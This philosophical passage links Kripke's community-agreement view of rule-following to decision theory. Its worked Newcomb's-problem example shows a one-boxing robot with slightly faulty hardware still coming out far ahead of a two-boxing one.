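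Kripke suggests, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that correctness comes from agreement in a community. People count a machine as adding when its answers match the ones they are inclined to give and check. This describes ordinary practice well, but it casts doubt on whether the correct answer is independent of what people accept. If a whole community agreed on 7, it is unclear what would make the answer wrong. A formalist cannot avoid this problem by appealing to derivations, because "this line follows by the rule" is also a claim about following a rule.

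Decision theorists can avoid the problem within their models by stipulating the agent's program. Slepnev's agent() is code in a formal language, and world() calls that code, so there is no device whose program is in doubt. Anyone who accepts the ordinary meaning of the code can then rely on theorems about its determined output. But those theorems apply to a robot or a person only if it runs this code without error.

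That condition can fail occasionally without changing which choice is better. Suppose a predictor reads a robot's code perfectly, but once in a thousand times the robot's hardware makes it do the opposite of what the code returns. A robot whose code returns "opaque box alone" averages 0.999 × 1,000,000 + 0.001 × 1,001,000 = $1,000,001. A robot whose code returns "both boxes" averages 0.999 × 1,000 = $999. The advantage of the first code is about as large as with perfect hardware. Kripke could still ask why the one movement in a thousand counts as the error and the other 999 count as correct.
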